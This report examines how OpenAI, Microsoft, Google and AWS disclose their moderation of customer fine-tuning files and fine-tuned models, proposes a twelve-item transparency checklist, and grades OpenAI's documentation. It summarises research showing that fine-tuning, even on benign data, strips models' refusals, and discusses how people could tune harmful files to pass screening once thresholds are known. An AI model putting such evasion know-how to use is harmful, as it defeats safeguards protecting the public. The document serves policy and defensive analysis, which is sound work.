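# How Specific Closed-Model Vendors' Public Documentation Is About Fine-Tuning Data Moderation

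## How hosted fine-tuning services check data and models

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model on a customer's own examples. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so that the model picks up a style, format or task. Some companies that keep their models' weights private have sold fine-tuning to outside customers. OpenAI and Google have done so on their own platforms, Microsoft has offered fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, and Anthropic has offered it for one Claude model through Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS. These companies differ in how much they disclose about screening the data customers upload and the resulting models. A published statement can range from a passing mention to a rule exact enough for an outsider to predict which files will fail.

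The customer supplies the examples in a JSONL file, a text file with one record per line. Each record holds a short conversation that ends in the answer the customer wants. In a sample file from Microsoft, one record opens with the instruction "Clippy is a factual chatbot that is also sarcastic". A user then asks for the largest planet, and the desired answer is "It's called Jupiter, you might have heard of it...or not." The file has ten records, the minimum Microsoft will train on, though the company considers hundreds or thousands best practice. OpenAI also requires at least ten and recommends starting with fifty, according to its developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*.

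Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the training as an optimisation problem. Let θ be the weights of the original model, and let record *i* consist of an instruction *s*ᵢ, a user's message *u*ᵢ and a target answer *a*ᵢ. Training looks for the change Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ; θ + Δθ)

The formula makes the answers in the customer's data as probable as possible, given the preceding messages. Nothing in it preserves the model's other behaviors, such as declining to help with a crime.

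Anyone who downloads the weights of an open model, such as Meta's Llama, can fine-tune it on private machines without anyone else having to see the data. In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer uploads a dataset, the vendor trains the model in its own environment, and the customer receives an address for querying the new model, but not its weights. The vendor therefore has every training file and finished model before the customer can use the result, so it can screen both.

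### Why vendors check

Vendors train their chat models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can weaken those refusals. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 for Llama-2 and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, gave them to the models before and after training, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness. Training on a small number of openly harmful examples removed most of the refusals, which is a reason to check customers' training files. But ordinary instruction data, such as the public datasets Alpaca and Dolly, also made the models more compliant with harmful requests, though to a lesser extent, and a reviewer would find nothing objectionable in those files. Qi and colleagues also expected that people with bad intentions would learn to write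 files that pass moderation and still undo the refusals.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, much larger test of the harmless-looking case, using 138 versions of eight open chat models, all fine-tuned on ordinary benign data. Refusal weakened in 84 of the 138, meaning that the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

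How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the kind of data. In the main set of runs, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 models trained on it, Dolly in 18 of 21 and a set of programming instructions in 15 of 21. Mathematical word problems and medical questions left refusals mostly unchanged in all but one model. Before fine-tuning, for example, Llama-3.1-8B declined to explain how to rob a bank. It began to lay out a plan after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still declined after the same amount of training on word problems.

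Cao and colleagues found that a simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the internal states of each of the 138 models, even though the models refused less. In at least one sense, this contradicts Qi and colleagues' suggestion that a model might simply forget its safety training.

Cao and colleagues trained each model on each dataset three times, changing only the random seed. Compliance with harmful requests differed between the three runs by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 pairings of model and dataset, some runs crossed the ten-point threshold and others did not. This is the more troublesome result for anyone designing a screening step, because the runs used the same training file and inspecting it could not have told them apart. These were open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to a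 vendor's closed models. The earlier work on GPT-3.5 Turbo shows, however, that the effect itself can occur in a hosted service.

### A job from upload to use

A job is one fine-tuning run, from uploaded file to finished or rejected model. In 2026 a customer posted a job's event log on OpenAI's developer forum, under the title *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*. The service validated the training file within a second, at 23:41:36, and queued the job. Training started a second later. The service saved two checkpoints, or copies of the model, during training. At 00:26:56 the log recorded a new fine-tuned model and, in the same second, "Evaluating model against our usage policies". The evaluation ended in an internal error, and the customer asked whether the finished model was usable.

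The first step, validation, checks the file's format. Microsoft's service does this automatically, and its guide requires JSONL, a particular text encoding and a size below 512 megabytes. None of these requirements concerns content, so a correctly formatted file of death threats would meet them.

A separate data check screens the content of the file before training starts. The clearest public account is Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. The service looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set severity level, the job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible. A threshold is a level like this, above which an example, a file or a model counts as failing. OpenAI's guide doesn't describe a data check, but its customers encounter one, or something like it. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning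 blocked*, a customer reports the error "unsafe training file" and mentions many other threads about the same message.

A data check examines only the text of the examples. It cannot measure what training will do to the model, so it cannot detect the Alpaca problem. The text also gives no direct evidence of what the customer wants the examples for. When Anthropic announced fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, its showcase was a version that moderates internet forums by spotting insults, threats and explicit content. Training data for such a moderator has to contain insults and threats. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a customer with this difficulty. The organisation was building a classifier, and the service rejected its training data, which included violent text. Removing that text would have defeated the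 purpose of the classifier.

After training, the model check tests the tuned model before the customer may deploy it. Microsoft's service simulates a conversation with the model and blocks deployment if harmful answers in the same four areas exceed an acceptable rate. OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold, and blocks it if too many test examples in a category fail. Because a model check measures behaviour, it can detect a loss of refusals whatever the cause, including an unlucky random seed. Intermediate checkpoints also need testing, and Microsoft releases the checkpoint of a paused job only once its safety evaluations are complete.

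A model check covers only the prompts the vendor tried, and a bad result does not identify the training records that caused it. The grading can also be wrong. A related Microsoft tool for testing finished applications uses one GPT-4o model to generate hostile prompts and a second to label the answers by risk, so its results depend on how well both models perform.

Google's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation after training, but it is not a model check in this sense, because the customer chooses what to measure. The worked example measures fluency.

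Once a model is deployed, a run-time filter can use a classifier to screen prompts and answers. Microsoft runs one in real time on both base and fine-tuned models. OpenAI also gives developers a free moderation classifier for screening text in their own applications. A run-time filter checks what people actually ask, which no test set can fully anticipate, and it doesn't depend on whether the model still refuses harmful requests. But because it judges the text that passes through it, it can miss harm that shows only across many requests.

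The run-time filter and the earlier checks can have different settings. Microsoft had allowed Ayala's organisation to modify the run-time filter, but the data check still rejected its examples. According to Microsoft's guide, this is because customers cannot change the safety evaluation's thresholds, which Microsoft sets regardless of how a customer's own filter is configured.

Account monitoring can reveal patterns of misuse that no single request would show, but only after the requests have come in. Microsoft uses algorithms and rules of thumb to look for recurring signs of misuse in a customer's traffic. It may then select a sample of prompts and answers for review, first by AI models and then by employees where necessary. Customers approved for modified monitoring are exempt from human review, though automated review may continue. AWS also reserves the right to use automated detection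 on Bedrock to find violations of its own terms and those of the companies whose models it hosts, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

### Who runs the service, and where the rules appear

A model may be fine-tuned for customers by the company that made it or by another company, and whose documentation matters depends on which one does the training. OpenAI runs its own fine-tuning service, which it closed to new customers in May 2026 and will close to new jobs on January 6, 2027. Google also runs its own service for its Gemini models, on what it now calls the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

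Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own environment, which does not interact with any service that OpenAI operates, and it does not make customers' training data available to OpenAI. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4o on Azure is therefore subject to Microsoft's checks, which cannot be inferred from OpenAI's 13 categories. Microsoft also extended GPT-4o training for its existing customers on its own schedule.

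Documentation of what happens to a Claude training file is split between Anthropic and Amazon. Anthropic announced fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku in July 2024, but the training took place in Bedrock, which AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* adds that the models run inside AWS, in accounts that the model providers cannot access.

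Those publications come in several kinds, and some are better evidence than others. Announcements are written to attract customers. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), for example, is mostly about accuracy, cost and satisfied clients, with a short item on safety and an assurance that training data stays in the customer's AWS environment. Developer guides explain how to run a job and give the fullest descriptions of data and model checks. Interface references, such as OpenAI's for creating a job or Google's *REST Resource* for its tuning jobs, list the fields that a program can send or read. A field or event type for moderation results is evidence that a check exists, even where no guide explains it.

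Error messages can be more informative than the guide because they come from the running system. Microsoft's sample message for a failed data check lists only the types of harm. The message Ayala received listed the type, violence, with the figure 70 beside it, and stated that the numbers of the offending lines would be provided.

Contract terms set out what customers must not do and how the vendor may respond. For example, Microsoft's product terms allow it to limit a customer's access after severe or recurring abuse, but this provision does not specify how Microsoft detects abuse.

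Short support answers can be firmer than the documentation behind them. The AWS support answer on Bedrock says that the service does not store customers' inputs or outputs and that no human has access to them. Amazon's abuse detection page for its European cloud says that AWS may store or review inputs and outputs "in certain limited circumstances". A customer who read only the support answer would expect stronger protection than the abuse detection page promises, although the two may reflect different dates or regions.

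## What a specific description of these checks would contain

Campaigners and legislators have pressed social media companies for years to explain how they remove posts. The resulting standards cover much of what a fine-tuning customer would want to know. In both social media and fine-tuning moderation, software checks someone's text against a policy, and a wrong rejection harms the person who supplied the text.

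### Two models of disclosure

The Santa Clara Principles are voluntary recommendations for companies that moderate what their users post. *Santa Clara Principles 1.0* (Raicu, Suzor and colleagues, 2018), the first version, has three headings. "Numbers" means regular counts of the posts a company flags and removes, by category of rule. "Notice" means telling users what the company removed, which clause it broke, how the company detected it and how to appeal. "Appeal" means that a person who took no part in the first decision reviews it, and that the user can add information and is given reasons for the outcome.

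The second edition of the Santa Clara Principles, which New America's *The Santa Clara Principles 2.0* (2021) dates to December 2021, expands the disclosures expected about automated systems. Companies should publish the main criteria these systems apply and the systems' accuracy rates, including how the rates change over time and differ between languages and categories. By then, twelve large companies, including Google, had endorsed the Principles. In *A Note to Regulators*, the coalition behind the Principles describes them as touchstones for comparing companies, not dictates.

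The other model is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services. Article 15 requires providers of intermediary services, such as social networks, to report on their moderation at least once a year. In the text from the Council of the European Union (2022), a report on automated moderation must include the precise purposes of the automation, any safeguards, and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error of the automated means". This wording is useful whether or not the Act applies to a company that trains AI models for its customers.

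*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) points out that the Act doesn't specify how to calculate accuracy or on what data. Literally, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, which can make a poor system look good when violations are rare. If one file in a hundred is harmful, a check that passes everything is 99% accurate. The paper instead recommends precision, the share of rejected items that really broke the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the system caught. A single summary figure would hide whether a platform removes too much or too little.

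The European Commission's later reporting template names precision and recall. But *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, argues that companies can still choose how to calculate their accuracy figure. A company could have staff re-review a random sample of decisions. It could also count as correct every decision that nobody successfully appealed, so granting fewer appeals would improve its score.

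Appeal counts are a poor substitute for error rates. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy gives an example from Meta's reports. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled within a quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful appeals more than doubled. Davy inferred that wrongful removals had increased at least somewhat, but could not work out how common they were because many people never appeal.

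### The checklist

For fine-tuning, a specific description would cover twelve items.

| Item | What a specific statement would give |
|---|---|
| Models and training methods | The models, and the ways of training them, to which the checks apply |
| Stage | Whether each check runs before training, after training or while the model is in use |
| Harm categories | A full list, with a definition and examples for each category |
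| Unit judged | Whether the check scores a message, a whole example, the file or the finished model |
| Detection method | The classifier or other method, and its version |
| Threshold per example | The score at which a single example or answer fails |
| Failures tolerated | The number or share of failures that blocks the job |
| What the customer is told | The contents of the rejection message |
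| Appeal or exemption | Who can ask for one, how, and who decides |
| Data retention and human review | How long the vendor keeps files, and when employees may read them |
| Error rates | False positives and false negatives, with the test data and period |
| Notice of changes | A dated record of what changed |

The first two items set the scope for the rest. Agarwal and colleagues require a published account to define its "slice", including the model version, the enforcement path and the time window, because results for one slice do not carry over to another. A vendor that checks training files for one model may treat a newer model differently, and the error rate of its data check does not apply to its model check.

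The rejection rule, which determines when classifier results block a job, consists of the harm categories, the unit judged, the threshold and the number of failures tolerated. If a description omits any of these, the outcome can be unpredictable. Suppose a file of 1,000 examples contains one violent message. The job fails if the vendor scores each message and tolerates no failures, but passes if the vendor tolerates failures in 1% of examples. It might also pass if the vendor scores whole conversations and a calm refusal follows the violent message. The closest either standard comes to asking for such details is the request in the Santa Clara Principles for the "key criteria used by automated processes for making decisions". The Principles are more demanding about categories, asking for detailed guidance with examples of permissible and impermissible content.

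The message to the customer is much like the statement of reasons that Article 17 of the DSA requires when a hosting service removes content or suspends an account. That statement must name the rule involved, disclose any use of automation and be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". For a rejected training file, that would mean identifying at least the category and the lines at fault.

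Both models also provide for appeals, and Article 20 of the DSA adds that online platforms may not decide complaints by automated means alone. But an appeal helps only when the check has made a mistake. Ayala's organisation had a legitimate need for violent examples, to train its violence classifier, and the check correctly found violence in its file. A customer in that position needs an exemption, so the checklist covers both appeals and exemptions.

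Data retention matters more for fine-tuning than for public posts, because a training file may contain a company's private records. Neither standard covers retention in detail, although Article 14 of the DSA requires providers to disclose human review in their terms.

A specific description would give both a check's false positive rate, which is the share of acceptable examples, files or models it rejects, and its false negative rate, which is the share of harmful ones it lets through. Both matter because customers worry mostly about false positives and the public mostly about false negatives.

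The last item, a dated record of changes, follows EU practice. Article 14 requires providers to tell users about significant changes to their terms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires transparency reports to carry a version and date, and every published version to stay online for at least five years. Without such a record, a customer whose file passed in March and failed in April cannot tell whether the file or the rule caused the failure.

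### The four grades

Each item gets one of four grades. It is *not stated* if the vendor's public documents contain nothing about it. It is *mentioned* if they show that it exists but not how it works. It is *described* if they describe how it works, but not precisely enough for anyone to check. It is *specified* if an outsider could predict an outcome from the vendor's statement or show that the statement is false.

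For data retention, "We keep training data for as long as necessary" is only a mention, while "We delete training files after the job unless a check flags them" is a description. "We delete training files within 30 days of the end of the job" is a specification, because a customer who finds the file still there on day 40 knows the vendor broke its commitment. The top grade requires this kind of test because, as Zornetta (2026) argues about online platforms, transparency means little unless outsiders can verify it.

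A specific statement can still be wrong, but its precision can help outsiders notice the error. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports that eight large platforms filed under the Commission's template and found problems with the data from all eight. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which is hard to believe because it is 65% more than the country's residents, businesses and monthly foreign tourists combined. Outsiders could not have noticed this problem if YouTube had reported only "millions of users".

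A policy doesn't have to be generous to get a high grade. For example, "We do not accept appeals" would count as specified. Vendors may also run checks that they never write about, so a low grade is not evidence that a check is missing.

Only what a vendor publishes can raise a grade. A sample error message in a developer guide counts, but an error message that a customer posts on a forum does not, because other customers could not have found it in the documentation before uploading their files.

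### Grading and rewriting a notice

Suppose a vendor's documentation contained only this invented sentence: "We use automated systems to screen training data, and jobs that violate our policies may fail."

Three of the twelve items count as mentioned. The vendor screens training data, so a data check exists, but the sentence doesn't state when it runs or whether a model check follows. "Our policies" implies harm categories without naming any, and "automated systems" mentions the detection method without describing it. The other nine items are not stated. The sentence also uses "may", so neither a rejection nor an acceptance could contradict it.

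An equally invented replacement could count as specified on all twelve:

> Version 4 of this notice, in force from February 1, 2027, applies to supervised fine-tuning of Model A and Model B, the only fine-tuning we offer. Before training, version 2 of Classifier C scores each example, as a whole conversation, from 0 to 1 for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. Our policy page defines these categories, with examples that pass and fail, and customers can run the classifier on their own files free of charge. An example fails if it scores 0.8 or higher in any category, and we reject the file if more than 1% of its examples fail. After training, we give the model 500 prompts per category, score its answers in the same way, and block deployment if more than 2% of the answers in any category fail. We do not filter prompts or answers once the model is in use. If we reject a file, we send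 the customer the line number, category and score of each failing example; if we block a model, we send the failure rate for each category. Customers have 30 days to appeal, and an employee who took no part in the decision will reply with reasons within ten working days. Customers building moderation tools can apply to the appeals team for an exemption from the data check. We delete training files 60 days after the job ends, and employees read them only to decide an appeal or exemption. In December 2026 we tested the data check on 1,000 acceptable and 1,000 harmful files, and it rejected 3% of the acceptable files and passed 8% of the harmful ones. We also tested the model check on 200 acceptable and 200 harmful models, and it blocked 2% of the acceptable models and passed 6% of the harmful ones. This version lowers the share of examples that may fail to 1%, from 2% in version 3 (August 1,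 2026). Earlier versions remain online.

A customer with 2,000 examples could now run the classifier before uploading. If 15 examples fail (0.75% of the file), the vendor should accept the file. If 25 fail (1.25%), the vendor should reject it. Any other result would show that the notice was wrong. This test requires free access to the classifier, because customers cannot apply the 0.8 threshold without the scores.

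The customer could not predict the model check's result in the same way, because they would not have the 500 prompts or the finished model. But the vendor promises to send the failure rates, which the customer could compare with the published limit of 2%.

Most of the longer notice describes decisions a vendor must already have made to run the checks. Error rates take extra work because somebody has to label the test files and models, and Agarwal and colleagues describe the cost of this kind of re-review as material and recurring. They also want companies to commit to a target in advance, because otherwise there is no target to miss, though they concede that a company could choose one that is easy to meet. Error rates from a past period are enough for the grade of "specified", as long as the vendor explains how it measured them.

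### The case for withholding thresholds

A vendor has a plausible reason not to publish a notice like this one. Someone with both the classifier and the threshold could rework harmful data in private until it passed, and the vendor would see only the final version. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* accepts in general terms that requiring explanations of AI systems can harm security, and suggests, as one option, giving the main factors in a decision.

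It is less clear how much protection secrecy provides. A determined customer can learn something about a hidden threshold by seeing which files fail. But each attempt takes time and leaves a record with the vendor, so secrecy probably slows such customers down and makes them easier to notice. That seems a good enough reason to keep exact numbers private.

The risk of helping people evade the checks is a much weaker reason to withhold other details. An overall false-positive rate tells customers how often the vendor wrongly rejects acceptable files, but does not help anyone disguise a harmful one. Explaining how to appeal tells evaders almost nothing, particularly if a person decides the appeal. A vendor can also announce that it has tightened its rules on violence without giving the new threshold. An overall false-negative rate reveals little, but a breakdown by language and category, which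 the second edition of the Santa Clara Principles requests, could show evaders where a check is weakest. Error rates therefore count as specified if the vendor publishes one overall false-positive rate and one overall false-negative rate for each check.

Both models of disclosure already allow some secrecy. Under the Santa Clara Principles, a company may withhold notice in cases such as spam, phishing and malware, but should set out these exceptions clearly in its rules. Article 17 of the DSA requires no statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content. A fine-tuning vendor could similarly state that it has a threshold and explain why it keeps the number private.

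The same allowance applies to the threshold per example and the number of failures tolerated, for which *described* counts as full disclosure. A vendor can reach that grade without publishing a number by explaining what the limit measures, who sets it, whether it differs between categories and whether customers can change it. A vendor that does not disclose that a limit exists still gets *not stated*, because disclosing its existence would not help anybody evade it.

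## What OpenAI's documentation says

OpenAI has a separate guide for each kind of fine-tuning it offers. Supervised fine-tuning, the default, trains a model on correct answers. Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and reinforcement fine-tuning rewards the model for answers that score well. Vision fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning with images in the examples. All four guides contain the same account of the model check, but they differ on the data check, which the supervised guide omits. OpenAI has little reason to improve these guides now, since it will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of them, on January 14, 2027.

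### The 13 categories

OpenAI's model check has 13 categories, each with a "predefined pass threshold", and too many failures in any one category will block a model. The table lists all 13 and marks those that also appear in the Moderation API, OpenAI's free classifier for developers.

| Category | What it covers | In the Moderation API? |
|---|---|---|
| advice | Advice or guidance that violates OpenAI's policies | No |
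| harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | Yes |
| hate | Hate based on race, religion, disability and similar grounds | Yes |
| hate/threatening | Hateful content that includes violence or serious harm to the group | Yes |
| highly-sensitive | Highly sensitive data that violates OpenAI's policies | No |
| illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts | Yes |
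| propaganda | Praise or assistance for ideology that violates OpenAI's policies | No |
| self-harm/instructions | Encouragement of self-harm, or instructions for it | Yes |
| self-harm/intent | A speaker's statement that they are harming themselves or intend to | Yes |
| sensitive | Sensitive data that violates OpenAI's policies | No |
| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services | Yes |
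| sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 | Yes |
| violence | Depictions of death, violence or physical injury | Yes |

OpenAI's Moderation API also has 13 categories, nine of which match the fine-tuning list, with practically identical definitions. The other four are harassment without threats, illicit acts involving violence or weapons, self-harm in general, and graphic violence. In their place, the fine-tuning list has advice, propaganda, sensitive and highly-sensitive.

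OpenAI seems to have copied the nine shared definitions without adapting them. Under the definition of hate, hateful content aimed at a non-protected group, such as chess players, counts as harassment. The Moderation API has a general harassment category, but the fine-tuning list includes only threatening harassment. A fine-tuned model that abuses chess players without threatening them therefore doesn't seem to fail in any category.

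More seriously, these definitions describe kinds of content, while a model check has to decide whether an answer was acceptable. An accurate answer about the Battle of the Somme depicts death and injury, and it is unclear whether it would fail under violence. The self-harm/intent category fits what a distressed user might write, but it is hard to see what answer from a model would fail it. OpenAI warns users of the Moderation API that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and advises against treating the scores as automatic blocking decisions. The model check may have the same weakness if it relies on the same classifier, but OpenAI doesn't disclose what the check relies on.

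A customer can still use the overlap by running the Moderation API on the answers in a training file before uploading it, which gives a score from 0 to 1 in each of the nine shared categories. High scores are a reason for caution, but they do not predict the result of the model check. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the classifier, so the same text may score differently later.

### Definitions that depend on other documents

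The definitions of advice, propaganda, sensitive and highly-sensitive add little to the category names except the phrase "that violates our policies". The guide doesn't specify which policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, are the obvious place to look, but they don't make this clear.

For advice, the closest rule forbids tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a model to draft advice for tenants. The firm seems to comply if a solicitor checks every draft, but it does not comply if it offers the model directly to tenants. The model's answers could be identical in both cases, so OpenAI cannot apply the rule as written by testing those answers. OpenAI must be using some other standard for this category, which it has not published.

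The policies also forbid aggregating or distributing others' private or sensitive information without authorisation, but do not distinguish between sensitive and highly sensitive data. The words "propaganda" and "ideology" do not appear in them, and the nearest rules concern terrorism, hate-based violence, political campaigning and election interference. A museum that trains a model to explain wartime posters could not tell from these rules how much quotation or sympathetic context the check would accept.

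For help with a failed category, OpenAI refers customers to its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Its rules and examples are supposed to suggest what training data to add. The link leads to the May 8, 2024 version, which OpenAI has since replaced. Course slides from UC San Diego link to a version dated September 12, 2025 and note that the document "keeps getting updated". The version OpenAI links to is also almost a year older than GPT-4.1, the main model in the supervised guide, which dates from April 2025. A customer could write examples to fit a rule that OpenAI has since changed. OpenAI also does not state that it grades the model check against any version of the Model Spec.

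### How results reach the customer

If a model fails, OpenAI adds a message to the fine-tuning job explaining which categories missed their thresholds. The customer can also open the job's "moderation checks" section or use a program to retrieve `moderation_checks` events from its event log. According to the guide, these events contain details about category results and enforcement.

OpenAI's documentation gives developers little help in writing a program that reads `moderation_checks` events. *List fine-tuning events*, the API reference for the event log, lists only two possible event types, "message" and "metrics". Neither the reference nor the guide includes a sample `moderation_checks` event. Events can carry additional data, but the reference lists its format as "unknown".

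OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* reference has a similar gap. It lists 19 fields and eight possible statuses, from "validating_files" to "cancelled", but no field for safety results and no status for a model that finished training and then failed the model check. Developers can't tell from it whether such a job would end as "succeeded" or "failed". An error field can name the parameter at fault, usually the training or validation file, which suits a rejected file better than a rejected model. The reference may be incomplete, since OpenAI's sample of a finished job includes fields that the reference omits.

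OpenAI is also unclear about when a model becomes available. In one part of the supervised guide, OpenAI says the model is ready to use as soon as the job finishes. In another, it says it assesses the model once the job is complete. Taken literally, this means a customer could use the model before OpenAI assesses it. Judging by the event log that a customer posted in 2026, the assessment takes place within the job, but the guide doesn't make this clear.

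In supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI saves a checkpoint, or usable copy of the model, after each of the last three passes through the data. OpenAI also doesn't specify in the guide whether these checkpoints go through the model check. For reinforcement fine-tuning, it does specify that the checkpoint created when a customer pauses a job goes through normal safety screening before the customer can use it.

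### What the guides disclose about the data check

Customers of supervised fine-tuning have received the error "unsafe training file", so some check of the data exists. The plainest description of such a check is in *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, where OpenAI explains that a training set must first pass automated screening "for product safety reasons". Screening begins when customers start a job, not when they upload the file, and takes longer for large files. Once a file has passed, customers can reuse it without delay. OpenAI also screens test datasets.

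This is useful for planning a job, but it doesn't help a customer prepare a file that will pass. OpenAI doesn't say what the screening looks for, how many records may fail or what message follows a failure. It also doesn't say whether a pass expires, or whether a file that has passed would need new screening if OpenAI tightened its rules.

The same screening probably applies to supervised fine-tuning, because customers upload both kinds of file in the same way. This is an inference from the upload instructions and the error message, and a customer who read only the supervised guide would not know to expect it.

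OpenAI describes screening the datasets used in reinforcement fine-tuning but doesn't mention screening the grader. In this method, the model produces its own answers, and a grader supplied by the customer scores them. The grader can be code or a prompt for another model. In OpenAI's worked example, the dataset asks questions about a fictional company's security, and the grader rewards a correct verdict and a well-supported explanation. The grader influences what the model learns at least as much as the dataset does. The model check would still test the fine-tuned model.

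OpenAI's guide to preference fine-tuning, *Direct preference optimization*, adds no rules about the content of training data. Each record contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a non-preferred one. OpenAI's example has two replies to a question about how cold it is in San Francisco, one with temperatures and one without. Some customers may need to include bad answers deliberately. For example, a company that wants its model to stop insulting people could put an insult in the non-preferred answer. A data check that treats all text in the file alike could reject the file because of that insult, and OpenAI doesn't address this case.

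The rules for images are much more concrete. According to the guide *Vision fine-tuning*, OpenAI scans images before training and excludes any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell humans from bots. A customer can therefore predict before uploading photographs of crowded streets that OpenAI will exclude them. The guide lists the reasons for skipping an image, such as "contains faces", and the only remedy it offers for these four kinds of content is to remove the image.

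The guide doesn't make clear whether OpenAI's rule against images of people covers paintings. Its own sample record shows the model an artwork, and the desired answer describes it as having "a central human subject", so the example breaks the rule if a painted figure counts as a person. The guide also doesn't explain what happens to the text of a record whose image the service skips, or how many images the service can skip before the whole job fails. Such a limit existed at least when a customer reported in *Vision Finetuning failure* that a job had failed because the service skipped too many images, all of them cartoons.

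OpenAI presents the image scan as a check for compliance with its usage policy, but the exclusions go well beyond that policy. The policy forbids certain uses of images, including building facial recognition databases without consent and using a person's likeness misleadingly, but it doesn't forbid all pictures of people. Readers therefore couldn't infer the vision rules from it.

### Policies, contracts and stored files

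Apart from the guides, OpenAI's documents add little about reviewing training files. The usage policies have a section on training models, but it concerns customers who use OpenAI's outputs to build rival models. The policies also state in general terms that OpenAI monitors and enforces its rules, and that anyone who thinks it has made a mistake in doing so can appeal. OpenAI may grant exceptions to "specific partners", depending on the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards.

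Neither the right to appeal nor the provision for exceptions mentions fine-tuning. The right to appeal is broad enough to cover a blocked model, though a customer would have to assume that it does. The exceptions fit less well because they permit uses that the policies would otherwise prohibit, and a company that wants to train a violence classifier, like Ayala's organisation, isn't asking to do anything prohibited. The worked-out example of an exception concerns national security and law enforcement. OpenAI describes no way to request an exemption from the data check.

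OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) mention fine-tuning files only to say that OpenAI's promise to protect customers from copyright and similar claims doesn't apply if the customer had no right to use the files. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement allows the company to use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. This clause is broad enough to cover screening training files, but it doesn't state that OpenAI screens them.

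In the same agreement, OpenAI warrants that the services will match their documentation "in all material respects", which makes the vagueness of the guides matter more. If OpenAI blocked a model without naming any category, a customer could cite the guide's promise of a message, but would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had misapplied a rule against "too many" failures.

OpenAI is more precise about storage. According to its page on customer data, the company keeps uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them, and customers can set a file to expire automatically. It keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to prevent harm. Approved customers can get Zero Data Retention for some services, but not for training files or fine-tuning jobs.

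OpenAI doesn't explain on this page when employees may read a training file. It may keep an image for manual review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in a request. For some customers and models, employees may also review content that a classifier has flagged as a possible violation.

OpenAI's documentation is even less specific about run-time filters. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Safety checks* included a statement that OpenAI ran safety checks on "all fine-tuned models". On fine-tuning, the November version only links to safety information. It also describes classifiers that sort requests to GPT-5 by risk and can lead OpenAI to cut off a customer's access. But the fine-tuning guides cover GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are older, and OpenAI doesn't state whether requests to customers' fine-tuned versions of these models go through similar classifiers. OpenAI's *Safety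 best practices*, a guide for developers, doesn't discuss fine-tuned models.

### Grades

| Item | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models and training methods | Described | The model check covers all four kinds of fine-tuning; only the reinforcement and vision guides describe a data check |
| Stage | Described | OpenAI places the model check after training and some data checks before it, but is unclear about checkpoints and run-time filters |
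| Harm categories | Described | A full list for the model check, with four near-empty definitions; none for screening text |
| Unit judged | Described | OpenAI judges the finished model category by category and scans images individually; the unit for text is unclear |
| Detection method | Mentioned | "Automated screening" for data; nothing about how OpenAI grades a model's answers |
| Threshold per example | Mentioned | Individual test examples can fail, by an unexplained standard |
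| Failures tolerated | Described | A predefined limit for each category in the model check |
| What the customer is told | Described | The names of failed categories, and reasons for skipped images; nothing about rejected text |
| Appeal or exemption | Mentioned | General provisions that do not refer to fine-tuning |
| Data retention and human review | Described | Clear rules on storage, but none on when employees may read training files |
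| Error rates | Not stated | No figures for any check |
| Notice of changes | Mentioned | The usage policies have a dated list of changes; the checks do not |

For the number of failures tolerated, "described" counts as full disclosure, and OpenAI's documentation barely meets that standard. It calls the threshold "predefined", which implies but does not state that OpenAI sets it and customers cannot change it.

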